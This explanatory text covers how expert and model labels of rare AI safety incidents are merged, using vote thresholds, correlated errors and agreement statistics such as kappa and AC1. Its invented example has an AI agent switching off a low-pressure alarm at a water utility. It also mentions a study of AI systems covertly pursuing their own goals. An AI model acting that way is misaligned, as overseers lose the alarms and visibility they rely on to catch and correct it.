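# Merging expert labels of rare safety incidents when the experts disagree

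## What experts label, and why they disagree about rare incidents

Organisations that track safety problems often ask several experts whether a reported event belongs in some category, such as "serious safety incident", and then combine the answers into a single *merged label*. An *incident* here is anything reported that somebody has to classify. A *rater* is a person or computer model that classifies incidents, and an *expert rater* is one with relevant training or experience. The merged label may come from a vote, a rule that ignores answers below a certain confidence, a statistical model of how often each rater errs, or a discussion among the raters.

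The choice of method for merging labels matters mainly when raters disagree, as they often do. Disagreements are hard to handle in safety work because the events people most want to find are rare, so nearly all reports concern something else, and because experts may differ over what a serious incident is. Reports about artificial intelligence (AI) make a good case to study because two public collections of them have published definitions and procedures. Human editors maintain the first, the AI Incident Database. The second, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that uses language models for most of the sorting.

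### From report to label

The first step is to collect reports and group them by event. People send the AI Incident Database news articles, court filings and other documents, and its editors attach each document to an event. The database held more than 3,000 documents on some 750 events when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The OECD monitor starts from Event Registry, a news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Even this grouping takes judgment. For example, a discriminatory algorithm helped lead Dutch authorities to wrongly accuse families of tax fraud, and Paeth and colleagues point out that an editor could record this as one event or as a separate event for each family. The number of incidents counted depends heavily on this choice.

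Screening then removes events that plainly fall outside the category, so experts never see a genuine case that is discarded by mistake. Editors of the AI Incident Database ask whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified in it, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) suggests asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. At the OECD monitor, a small language model discards events that seem irrelevant and a larger one rechecks the rest, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. About 1,000 AI-related events enter this process on an average day. The OECD gives two different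 figures for how many incidents or hazards remain, around 10 and around 30, so the process discards roughly 97 to 99 per cent of events.

The surviving reports go to raters, who ideally work alone and from the same written definitions. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which classifies events from the AI Incident Database by risk and severity, followed this design in a small pilot. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports on ten incidents, applied the same instructions and used no outside knowledge. They disagreed on some classifications, then discussed the differences and settled on one label for each rating.

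Labels there were merged through discussion. The OECD monitor's method is closer to a vote. Models classify each article about an event separately, and the event takes the most common classification. If an event is first labeled an incident but two of its three articles are classified as hazards, its label changes to hazard. Individual answers can be kept after merging, as on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page for a single annotator, but most later work uses the merged label.

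Some of that work is counting incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks how attention shifts among them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw count doesn't separate how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often a given amount of use does harm. Labelling errors distort the count further. Labels can also be used to test or train software. The MIT team tested eight language models against its consensus labels, and suggests that a larger set could be used to fine-tune a model for the task.

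The remaining use is escalation, which means passing the incident to an authority. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a framework for deciding whether to escalate an incident for international coordination, send an alert, or discard it. Legal triggers can be very high. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, uses thresholds such as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Missing one incident barely changes a trend line, but at the escalation stage it may mean that no authority hears of the incident.

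### Incidents, issues and hazards

The two organisations define "incident" differently, and both definitions are narrower than the broad sense above. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record what public sources allege and do not rule on every factual claim. An *issue* is an alleged harm or near harm that has yet to occur or come to light. The category dates from 2022, when a backlog had built up of reports that concerned AI risks but described no harmful event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of a report that slight changes to street signs can fool machine-learning systems, which was an issue rather than an incident because nobody had yet exploited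 the weakness.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a *hazard*.

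Experts therefore classify near misses differently. The AI Incident Database lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident, because the behaviour would have caused harm if other circumstances hadn't prevented it. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues planned to bring the database's "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", but the editors' guide of October 2026 still counts a near harm as an incident. The guide requires that something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power has caused a near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually hasn't. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, complains in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that conflicting definitions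 make comparable research difficult.

Experts must also judge severity. The OECD's definition of a *serious incident* includes death, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but Perset and Aranda add that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. Because the definitions use words like "plausibly" and "serious", raters have to supply part of the meaning themselves.

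### Base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate

The *base rate* is the share of all reports that truly belong to the category sought. It depends on which reports are counted, so screening out irrelevant ones raises the base rate among the rest. Usually nobody knows it exactly. The OECD's 10 or 30 events in 1,000 are the share that its models let through, which would equal the true share only if the models missed as many events as they wrongly let through.

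Two further numbers describe a rater. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the rater says yes to a genuine case. The *false-positive rate* is the probability that the rater says yes to a report that isn't one. It is easily confused with the share of the rater's yes answers that are wrong, which also depends on the base rate. The two numbers need to be read together, because a rater who says yes to everything has perfect sensitivity but the worst possible false-positive rate. A rater who becomes more cautious about saying yes will generally lower both.

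All of these definitions rest on the word "genuine". They assume that each report has a correct answer, whether or not anybody knows it.

### Four ways to split three experts

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) credits Sandri and colleagues (2023) with dividing the causes of disagreement into sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Subjectivity dominated in their data, which was offensive language. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) identifies five causes from 132 publications and ten interviews: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. For incident reports, four causes are enough: slips, missing information, unclear category boundaries, and different views of what counts as dangerous. A rater's identity affects the labels mainly through those views.

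Take an invented report:

> A city water utility uses an AI agent to schedule its pumps. On Sunday night the agent switched off a low-pressure alarm that had sounded eleven times in an hour. Pressure then fell in two districts for forty minutes. An engineer on a routine visit noticed a gauge reading, turned the alarm back on and restored the pressure. The utility knows of no resulting illness.

A water engineer, an AI researcher and a lawyer must each say whether this is a serious safety incident.

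Suppose first that the lawyer is on her eightieth report of the day. She misreads it as saying that the engineer switched off the alarm, so she sees no role for the AI agent and answers no, while the other two answer yes. Her answer is a slip, because she would change it if she reread the second sentence.

Now suppose that all three read carefully. The report doesn't say whether the utility had given the agent permission to silence alarms, or whether the alarm would have brought anyone to the pumps sooner. The water engineer assumes that the agent had permission and that silencing the alarm didn't delay the repair, and votes no. The other two assume that the agent exceeded its authority and delayed the repair. Both readings are reasonable, and none of the experts can check theirs. Such gaps are common. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that incident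 databases usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, that investigators would need to establish causes. Some facts can't be recovered because a system kept no adequate logs or somebody destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues say that it may be impossible to find out what would have happened without the AI system.

Even with full logs, experts can disagree about what a category covers. The lawyer votes no on whether forty minutes of low pressure is a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, because she reads "disruption" more strictly than her colleagues do. Experts can also disagree about whether the engineer's visit was a lucky outside intervention, which would make the event a near harm under the AI Incident Database's rule, or part of the utility's safeguards working as intended. Legal terms can also be unclear. Under the EU AI Act, "serious harm to a person's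 health" triggers reporting, but Gomez and colleagues object that developers have no measurable threshold for "serious". When annotators applied a harm taxonomy to the AI Incident Database, repeated work on definitions and examples reduced the variation between them but did not remove it.

Finally, the three may agree on every fact and on the wording and still disagree on the label. The AI researcher votes yes because he sees an agent that turns off an alarm meant for humans as an early sign of systems slipping out of human control, however mild the outcome. The water engineer, who has watched operators silence nuisance alarms for thirty years, sees an ordinary fault with an ordinary fix, and the lawyer agrees with her. Rereading the report won't change their minds. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found a similar split among experts who judged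 the safety of mental-health AI. It traced the split to different clinical philosophies and concluded that arithmetic on the experts' scores could not resolve it.

### Noise around a true answer

Most methods for merging labels assume that each report has a true answer, that each rater judges it with some random error, and that different raters' errors are independent. If so, combining several raters' answers should bring the result closer to the truth.

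Of the four sources of disagreement, only slips fit the assumptions behind voting. When the lawyer misreads a sentence, there is still a correct answer, and her colleagues are unlikely to make the same mistake. Even slips can be shared, though, if, say, a badly designed form misleads everyone. When information is missing, there may well be a true answer, but every rater lacks the same information. Adding raters brings the vote closer to what experts typically assume in such cases, and that assumption can be wrong however many of them share it. When a boundary is unclear, there is no single correct answer until somebody defines it. Different views of danger may rest partly on forecasts that could be tested later, and partly on values. Either way, a vote measures how common each view is on the panel. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) draws on a similar, older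 distinction between random disagreement and systematic disagreement, which comes from ambiguous instructions or annotators' stable leanings.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) recommend a different remedy for each cause of disagreement: training and quality control when annotators misunderstand the task or make mistakes, clearer wording when the policy is ambiguous, and deliberation when annotators hold different values. They argue that majority voting does not distinguish between these causes. They also acknowledge that ambiguity and differences in values are hard to separate, because clarifying a vague rule often requires a value choice.

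The votes alone don't show the source of a disagreement either, since each version of the water-utility case ends in a two-to-one split. Asking raters to explain themselves takes time, and their explanations may be rationalisations. Oesterling and colleagues instead fitted a simple model to each annotator's past labels to infer which features of a text lead that annotator to call it unsafe. Their models matched the labels of AI annotators more than 80 per cent of the time. The approach looks harder to apply to rare incidents, because a rater may say yes only a handful of times, which leaves few examples for fitting a model.

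### An example with numbers

We can use a fixed example to compare ways of merging labels. An organisation receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 are genuine serious incidents. The base rate is therefore 1 per cent, close to the lower of the OECD monitor's two figures. Three raters read every report and answer yes or no. Each rater says yes to a genuine incident with probability 0.7 (the sensitivity) and to any other report with probability 0.05 (the false-positive rate).

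The raters also judge independently. Among the genuine incidents, one rater's yes makes another's neither more nor less likely, and the same holds among the remaining reports. The figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is optimistic. It treats every disagreement as an accidental mistake, as if each report had a true answer and the raters shared no gaps in their knowledge.

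## Counting votes: majority, unanimity and other thresholds

The simplest way to merge answers is to count the yes votes. An organisation chooses a number k, the *vote threshold*, and labels a report an incident if at least k of its n raters say yes. With three raters, k = 1 requires only one yes, k = 2 requires a majority, and k = 3 requires unanimity.

Suppose that each rater says yes to a certain kind of report with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of at least k yes votes is then

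P(at least k yes) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j raters out of n. Using the raters' sensitivity as p gives the sensitivity of the whole panel. Using their false-positive rate gives the panel's false-positive rate.

In the running example, each rater has a sensitivity of 0.7. The chance that exactly two of three say yes to a genuine incident is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, and the chance that all three do is 0.7³ = 0.343. These add up to 0.784, so a two-vote threshold catches about 78 out of 100 genuine incidents. Each rater has a 0.05 chance of saying yes to an ordinary report, so the chance that at least two do is 0.00725, which means about 72 false alarms among the 9,900 ordinary reports.

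| Rule | Genuine incidents caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Reports labelled "incident" | Share of those that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 70 | 495 | 565 | 12% |
| At least one of three | 97 | 1,412 | 1,509 | 6% |
| At least two of three | 78 | 72 | 150 | 52% |
| All three | 34 | 1 | 36 | 97% |

So the same reports and answers produce about 1,509 incidents under a one-vote rule, 150 under a majority rule and 36 under a unanimity rule, when 100 are real. If a database moved from a one-vote rule to a majority rule, its incident count would fall tenfold even if the number of real incidents stayed the same.

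The majority rule beats a single rater here on both kinds of error, but nearly half of its positive labels are wrong, and that proportion rises as incidents get rarer. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched 183,420 chatbot and command-line transcripts posted online for signs of AI systems covertly pursuing goals of their own, and counted 698 incidents, or 0.4 per cent. At that base rate, 10,000 reports would contain 40 genuine cases. The majority rule would catch 31 of them and raise 72 false alarms.

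Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare these voting rules. Unanimity labels 99.3 per cent of the reports correctly and the majority rule 99.1 per cent, but answering no to all 10,000 would score 99.0 per cent.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published a mathematical argument for trusting majorities in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it in modern form. Suppose that a yes-or-no question has a correct answer, that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of finding it, and that voters succeed or fail independently of one another. Then the probability that the majority is correct increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time with three voters, 84 per cent with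 five and 87 per cent with seven.

Two of the theorem's premises, competence and independence, matter for incident labelling. Competence looks easy to satisfy because nearly all reports are ordinary and raters rarely label those as incidents. Even raters more cautious than those in the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.4 and the same false-positive rate of 0.05, would each label about 94 per cent of all reports correctly, far above one half.

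On genuine incidents, though, these raters are wrong more often than right, and voting makes that worse. One rater catches 40 of the 100 genuine incidents, a majority of three catches 35, a majority of five catches 32, and a majority of seven catches 29. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) prove in *Minority Reports* that adding two voters to an odd-sized panel lowers the chance of a wrong majority only if each voter errs less than half the time. When there are two kinds of error, raters have to meet that condition separately for genuine incidents and for ordinary reports.

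Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, worked out how majority voting performs when raters are so cautious that each misses more than half of genuine incidents. As the panel grows, the majority's chance of catching a genuine incident approaches zero, while its overall accuracy approaches the share of ordinary reports. If 99 per cent of reports are ordinary, a large panel can be about 99 per cent accurate and still miss nearly every incident.

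Their remedy is to keep pooling the votes but change the threshold. If the required share of yes votes lies between the raters' false-positive rate and their sensitivity, a large enough panel will make few errors of either kind. For the cautious raters, that range is 5 to 40 per cent, so a majority threshold is too high. With seven of them and a threshold of two yes votes (29 per cent), the panel catches 84 genuine incidents and raises 439 false alarms, compared with 40 and 495 for a single cautious rater. However, the guarantee applies only to large panels. The one-of-three rule in the table above is also within the range for its raters, but it nearly triples a single rater's false alarms.

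### How rarity makes raters miss more

Expert raters might well have a sensitivity below one half, because people who seldom see a genuine case become less willing to say yes. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect* and have found it in people who read X-rays and people who screen airport baggage. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined how it affects votes. Their raters had to pick out cancerous cells, called blasts, from images of white blood cells.

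They began by reanalysing earlier laboratory data. In one experiment, 57 students classified images in blocks where 10, 50 or 90 per cent showed blasts. The students knew the percentage and, after practice, got no feedback. At 10 per cent, the average student missed 51.1 per cent of the blasts. As blasts became more common, students missed a smaller share of them but wrongly flagged a larger share of the healthy cells, reaching more than half at 90 per cent. A second experiment with 25, 50 and 75 per cent blasts showed the same pattern.

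Epping and colleagues then merged the answers of one, three, five or seven students by majority. Larger panels made fewer errors in almost every condition, but at 10 per cent they missed more blasts than smaller ones did. This happened because the average student was wrong about a blast slightly more often than right, which violates Condorcet's competence premise. If each student had independently missed 51.1 per cent of blasts, a panel of seven would have missed 52.4 per cent, slightly more than a single student despite six extra readings of every image.

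The field experiment took place on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The researchers randomly split its users into four groups, and 290 people took part. In every group, blasts made up 20 per cent of the images that needed labels. A third of all the images were test images with known answers, mixed in with the rest, and participants learned the correct answer after each one. Blasts made up 20 per cent of the test images for two groups and 50 per cent for the other two. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability.

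When blasts were as rare in the test images as in the rest, individuals missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of them. Merging nine yes-or-no answers reduced the misses to 28 per cent. Three changes helped further:

- Balanced feedback, with blasts in half of the test images, reduced misses and increased false alarms, so that the two error rates came closer together.
- Asking for probabilities hardly changed how many blasts individuals missed, but an average of nine probabilities missed fewer than a count of nine votes.
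- Correcting the probabilities against the test images worked best, provided that the researchers corrected the panel's average as well as each person's answers. Misses fell to about 9 per cent, with false alarms at about 3 per cent.

Correcting only the individuals backfired by making them even more reluctant to say yes, and they then missed 58 per cent of blasts. The averages of their corrected answers were far too low. About three quarters of the images that a panel rated between 29 and 43 per cent likely to be blasts were in fact blasts. The second correction pushed many of those averages above 50 per cent, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold for a yes.

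It is unclear how far these results apply to safety incidents. The participants were students and users of a labelling app, and even the rarest blasts were ten times as common as incidents are in the running example. Two of the remedies also require cases with known answers. Pathologists can supply those for blood cells, but an organisation that tracks AI incidents may have few reports with an undisputed label. It can still choose how many serious incidents to include in training, which matters because raters who practise on a realistic mix of one in a hundred may learn mainly to say no.

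### When raters share their errors

Keeping raters apart doesn't make their votes statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes causal from statistical independence. Raters who vote in secret cannot influence each other, so their votes are causally independent. But they may still have read the same misleading article or trained in the same methods, so when one makes a mistake, another is more likely to make the same one. Experts on AI incidents usually share reading, training and written instructions.

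A small change to the running example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that two thirds of the genuine incidents are well documented, and each rater recognises 95 per cent of them. Reports of the remaining third leave out a decisive fact, and each rater recognises only 20 per cent of those. Each rater still catches 70 of the 100 incidents, but a two-of-three majority now also catches only 70, compared with 78 if the raters were independent. The one-vote rule catches 83 instead of 97, and unanimity catches 57 instead of 34. A majority of a thousand such raters would find nearly all the well-documented incidents and almost none of the others, about 67 in total.

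The effect on false alarms is similar. If 5 per cent of ordinary reports look alarming enough that each rater says yes to 60 per cent of them, and the overall false-positive rate stays at 0.05, majority voting produces 333 false alarms instead of 72. This is a serious loss, because most of the benefit of voting on rare events comes from removing false alarms.

Statisticians often express shared error as an effective number of votes:

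effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. In the example with the badly documented reports, ρ is about 0.6 for genuine incidents, so three raters count for about as much as 1.4 independent raters.

Real panels of language models reach values like that. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models were worth 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. Unanimous panel answers were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent expected from independent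 voters of the same ability. The best single model did about as well as the panel on this set and clearly better on two others. By the same formula, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. They also shared errors, but far fewer than the models did.

Choosing better models, or models from different companies, may not make their votes more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two responses. On one benchmark, each model was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Adding weaker models with different weaknesses to a panel of six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8.

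However, a higher effective number of votes did not always mean better labels. That mixed panel was right on 91.5 per cent of the pairs, while the three leading models alone were right on 93.3 per cent. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn against using the effective number to predict a majority's accuracy. It is most useful for judging how much weight to give unanimity.

### Votes in AI incident research

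Researchers who sort AI incidents already use votes of this kind, usually cast by models. The simplest design asks one model several times. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues had GPT-4o classify each event in the AI Incident Database three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. They had used the same procedure on risks that developers describe in their documentation, and a check of 50 of those risks found 84 per cent agreement with manual labels.

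Taking a majority over repeated runs of one model helps when the model may answer the same question differently on different runs, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) went further and took a majority over ten differently worded prompts to one model. The consistency score rose to 0.95, but the paper cautions that consistent labels aren't necessarily correct. Even retraining a model leaves much of the error in place. When Hossain and colleagues compared two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training, the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and the second judge added about a tenth of a vote. Three runs of one model are therefore better counted as one rater with less random noise.

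It is somewhat better to start with two models from different companies. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used one model from Anthropic and one from Google to label 253 reports of AI agents causing harm. The two models independently labelled each incident on six points, such as the root cause and whether there was an attacker. They disagreed on at least one point in 134 incidents. A third model, from OpenAI, then labelled those incidents, and the majority answer became the final label.

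Sending only the split cases to a third rater gives the same labels as asking all three about every report, as long as the third rater doesn't see the earlier answers. Once two of the three agree, the third vote cannot change the majority. In the running example, the first two raters would disagree on about 983 of the 10,000 reports, so the third would read only those. Reports on which the first two agree, including the 9 genuine incidents to which both say no, never get a third vote, but this matters only if somebody wants to use the votes later.

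Agreement between different models can also hide a badly defined category. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson used three models to sort 6,639 incidents into the 20 categories of a software-security project. A human check found that 93 per cent of the incidents filed under prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, belonged there. Only 13 per cent of those filed under weaknesses in vector databases, which store text as numbers for a model to search, were correctly placed. Lambros and Wilson attribute this to overlap with a neighbouring category, the poisoning of a model's data. More votes would not have removed that overlap, but they recorded whether all three models agreed, two agreed or none did, so that users can treat the three groups differently.

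### Setting the threshold by the cost of errors

Lowering the vote threshold catches more incidents but adds false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how bad a missed incident is relative to a false alarm. In the running example, going from unanimity to two votes catches 44 more genuine incidents and adds about 71 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed incident is more than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Going from two votes to one catches only 19 more and adds 1,340 false alarms, so a missed incident would have to be at least 71 times as bad.

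Between those two ratios the majority rule is best. If an analyst needs an hour to dismiss a false alarm, the one-vote rule is justified once missing an incident is worse than losing 71 hours of an analyst's time. Missing an event anywhere near the thresholds in California's SB 53 would be far worse than that, but the rule probably isn't justified for a yearly count of minor incidents. One organisation may therefore need two thresholds for the same votes, a low one for deciding what to escalate and a higher one for its statistics.

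The best voting threshold also depends on the base rate. If better screening raised the share of genuine incidents from 1 to 10 per cent, and the raters behaved as before, the one-vote rule would be best whenever a miss was more than 6.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

This suggests requiring more votes when incidents are rarer, but only if the raters' own behaviour stays fixed. Marshall and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for raters who have already adjusted to rarity. A rater who knows that incidents are rare, or that false alarms are harmful, will sensibly say yes less often, and their sensitivity may fall below one half. If so, the panel needs fewer than half of its votes to be yes. An organisation that tells its experts to use the word "serious" sparingly and then requires a majority applies the same caution twice. To choose a threshold well, it would have to know roughly how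 often its raters miss genuine incidents, and whether some miss far more than others, since these thresholds count every vote equally.

Adding raters can ease the trade-off between missed incidents and false alarms. *The Calculus of Committee Composition* frames the choice as adding judges until the cost of one more equals the expected saving from fewer errors. In the running example, requiring at least two votes from five independent raters catches 97 genuine incidents, the same number as the one-of-three rule, but reduces false alarms from 1,412 to 224. This takes 20,000 more readings, so it is worthwhile if dismissing a false alarm takes more work than about 17 readings. Errors shared among raters would reduce the benefit.

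Liao and colleagues trained a model to predict which annotators would disagree with the eventual majority about images of street scenes, and cancelled those assignments to save money. In simulations, this removed more than 35 per cent of the work and preserved more than 99.9 per cent of the majority labels. The method would be risky for rare incidents. They measured success by agreement with the original majority, so the test cannot detect cases where the lone dissenter was right. When raters are cautious, those are the cases a safety organisation most needs to hear about.

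### Ties and abstentions

An even-sized panel can tie, and deciding how to count a tie means choosing a threshold. With four raters like those in the running example, counting a tie as yes catches 92 genuine incidents and raises 139 false alarms, while counting it as no catches 65 and raises 5. By the same reasoning as before, a tie should count as yes if missing an incident is more than about five times as bad as raising a false alarm.

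If ties are broken by tossing a coin, a fourth rater adds nothing, because the panel still catches 78 incidents and raises 72 false alarms, as it does with three raters. Kohli's panel settled its few ties with a calculation that works like a coin toss but always gives the same result for the same votes, which makes the labels reproducible but no more accurate. Liao and colleagues count ties as errors, and so do Hossain and colleagues. The latter got ten votes from five models by prompting each in two ways, and saw ties on 13 per cent of the pairs in one benchmark. Counting ties as errors is reasonable for scoring a method, but a working database still needs a label for each tied report.

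Odd-sized panels can also tie when there are more than two possible answers. In Wang and colleagues' study of AI agents, the three models gave three different answers for 22 labels. Another run of a model applied written tie-break rules to these labels and recorded its reasons, and one of the researchers made the final decision.

Abstentions change the threshold less visibly. If the rule requires two yes votes and one of three raters declines to answer, the remaining two must agree, and the chance of catching a genuine incident drops from 78 to 49 per cent. If the rule requires at least half of the votes cast, one yes is enough, and the chance rises to 91 per cent, with a false-positive rate of almost 10 per cent. When an organisation's procedure requires a "majority" without specifying whether that means a majority of all raters or of votes cast, the threshold is unclear whenever someone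 abstains.

Even scattered abstentions can make a panel miss many more incidents. If each rater skips a fifth of the reports at random and the rule still requires two yes votes, the panel catches 59 genuine incidents instead of 78. In practice, raters probably skip the reports that are hardest to judge, so the additional misses would be among the badly documented and unfamiliar incidents. Using a substitute for each abstaining rater keeps the threshold where it was, but a substitute can't supply facts missing from the report.

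## Agreement statistics when almost every answer is no

The running example specifies how often each rater errs, which is enough to count the mistakes of every voting rule. A real organisation rarely knows those error rates, so it usually measures how often raters agree on the same reports and takes high agreement as a sign that the labels are sound. When almost every answer is no, different measures of agreement can give values anywhere from nearly 0 to nearly 1 for the same two raters.

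### Two raters and 10,000 reports

Take two raters from the running example. Of the 100 genuine incidents, both say yes to 49, they split on 42, and both miss 9. Of the 9,900 ordinary reports, both say yes to about 25, they split on about 940, and both dismiss the other 8,935. Somebody who sees only the answers gets this table:

| 1% base rate | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
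| First rater: yes | 74 | 491 | 565 |
| First rater: no | 491 | 8,944 | 9,435 |
| Total | 565 | 9,435 | 10,000 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of reports to which both raters give the same answer:

percent agreement = (a + d) / N

Here a is the number of reports that both raters labeled yes, d is the number that both labeled no, and N is the total number of reports. The result is 9,018 out of 10,000, or 0.90. Nearly all of this comes from reports that both raters labeled no.

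*Positive agreement* leaves those out. It is the share of yes answers that the other rater matches:

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

where b and c count the reports to which only the first or only the second rater says yes. The two raters say yes 1,130 times between them, and the other rater matches about 148 of those answers, which gives 0.13. *Negative agreement* replaces a with d and comes to 0.95. So when one rater calls a report an incident, the other usually doesn't, even though the two agree on nine reports out of ten.

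### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Two people who never read the reports would still agree sometimes, and they would agree very often if both nearly always said no. Most agreement statistics try to remove this part with the same formula:

(Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed percent agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The statistics differ mainly in how they calculate Pₑ. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that nobody can observe Pₑ directly. Each statistic calculates it from a model of how raters would answer if nothing in the reports made them agree.

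For *Cohen's kappa*, chance means two raters who say yes as often as the real ones do, but without regard to the report. If the first says yes to a share p₁ of the reports and the second to a share p₂, then

Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Each rater in the example says yes to 5.65 per cent of the reports, so Pₑ is 0.893. Their observed agreement is only slightly higher, at 0.902, so kappa is 0.08.

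*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to any number of raters, provided that every report gets the same number of answers. It starts from the share of rater pairs who agree on each report:

Pᵢ = Σ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the answers j,

where n is the number of raters and nᵢⱼ is how many of them gave answer j to report i. With three raters, a unanimous report scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores one third. Pₒ is the average of these scores. For chance agreement, all the answers go into one pool with a share p of yes answers, and Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)². All three raters in the running example together also score 0.08. The third rater makes the merged label better but leaves Fleiss' kappa where it was, because the statistic describes a typical pair of raters.

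*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how often two answers to the same report differ. Dₑ is how often two answers drawn at random, without replacement, from the pool of all answers would differ. Alpha can handle missing answers, which matters when raters abstain, and it can count some disagreements as worse than others. In the example, alpha is again 0.08. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) equates alpha for two raters with Cohen's kappa, but that holds only when both raters say yes equally often. The formulas in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues, 2024) show that in large samples alpha approaches Scott's pi, the two-rater form of Fleiss' kappa. Because pi and alpha pool the answers, they give lower values than Cohen's kappa when one rater says yes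 much more often than the other.

*Gwet's AC1* rests on a different picture of chance. The statistician Kilem Gwet assumed that a rater either knows the answer and gets it right or is unsure and guesses at random. If at least one of two raters guesses on a yes-or-no question, they will agree half the time by luck. Gwet estimated how often guessing happens from how evenly the answers divide, using 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when half the answers are yes and close to 0 when nearly all are no. Half of that is the chance agreement:

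Pₑ = 2p(1 − p)

With more than two possible answers, AC1's formula for chance agreement becomes Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (K − 1), where K is the number of answers and pⱼ is the share of answer j. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this value never exceeds 0.5. In the running example it is only 0.107, so AC1 discounts little of the agreement as chance and comes to 0.89.

### Weighted kappa for ordered scales

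Raters often place an incident on a severity scale, where confusing "minor" with "serious" is a smaller disagreement than confusing "minor" with "catastrophic". Weighted kappa takes this into account:

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of incidents that the first rater puts in category i and the second in category j, eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the raters' answers were unrelated, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty for that disagreement. Linear weights make the penalty equal to the number of steps between the two categories, and quadratic weights use the square of that number. If every disagreement carries the same penalty, the formula gives Cohen's kappa.

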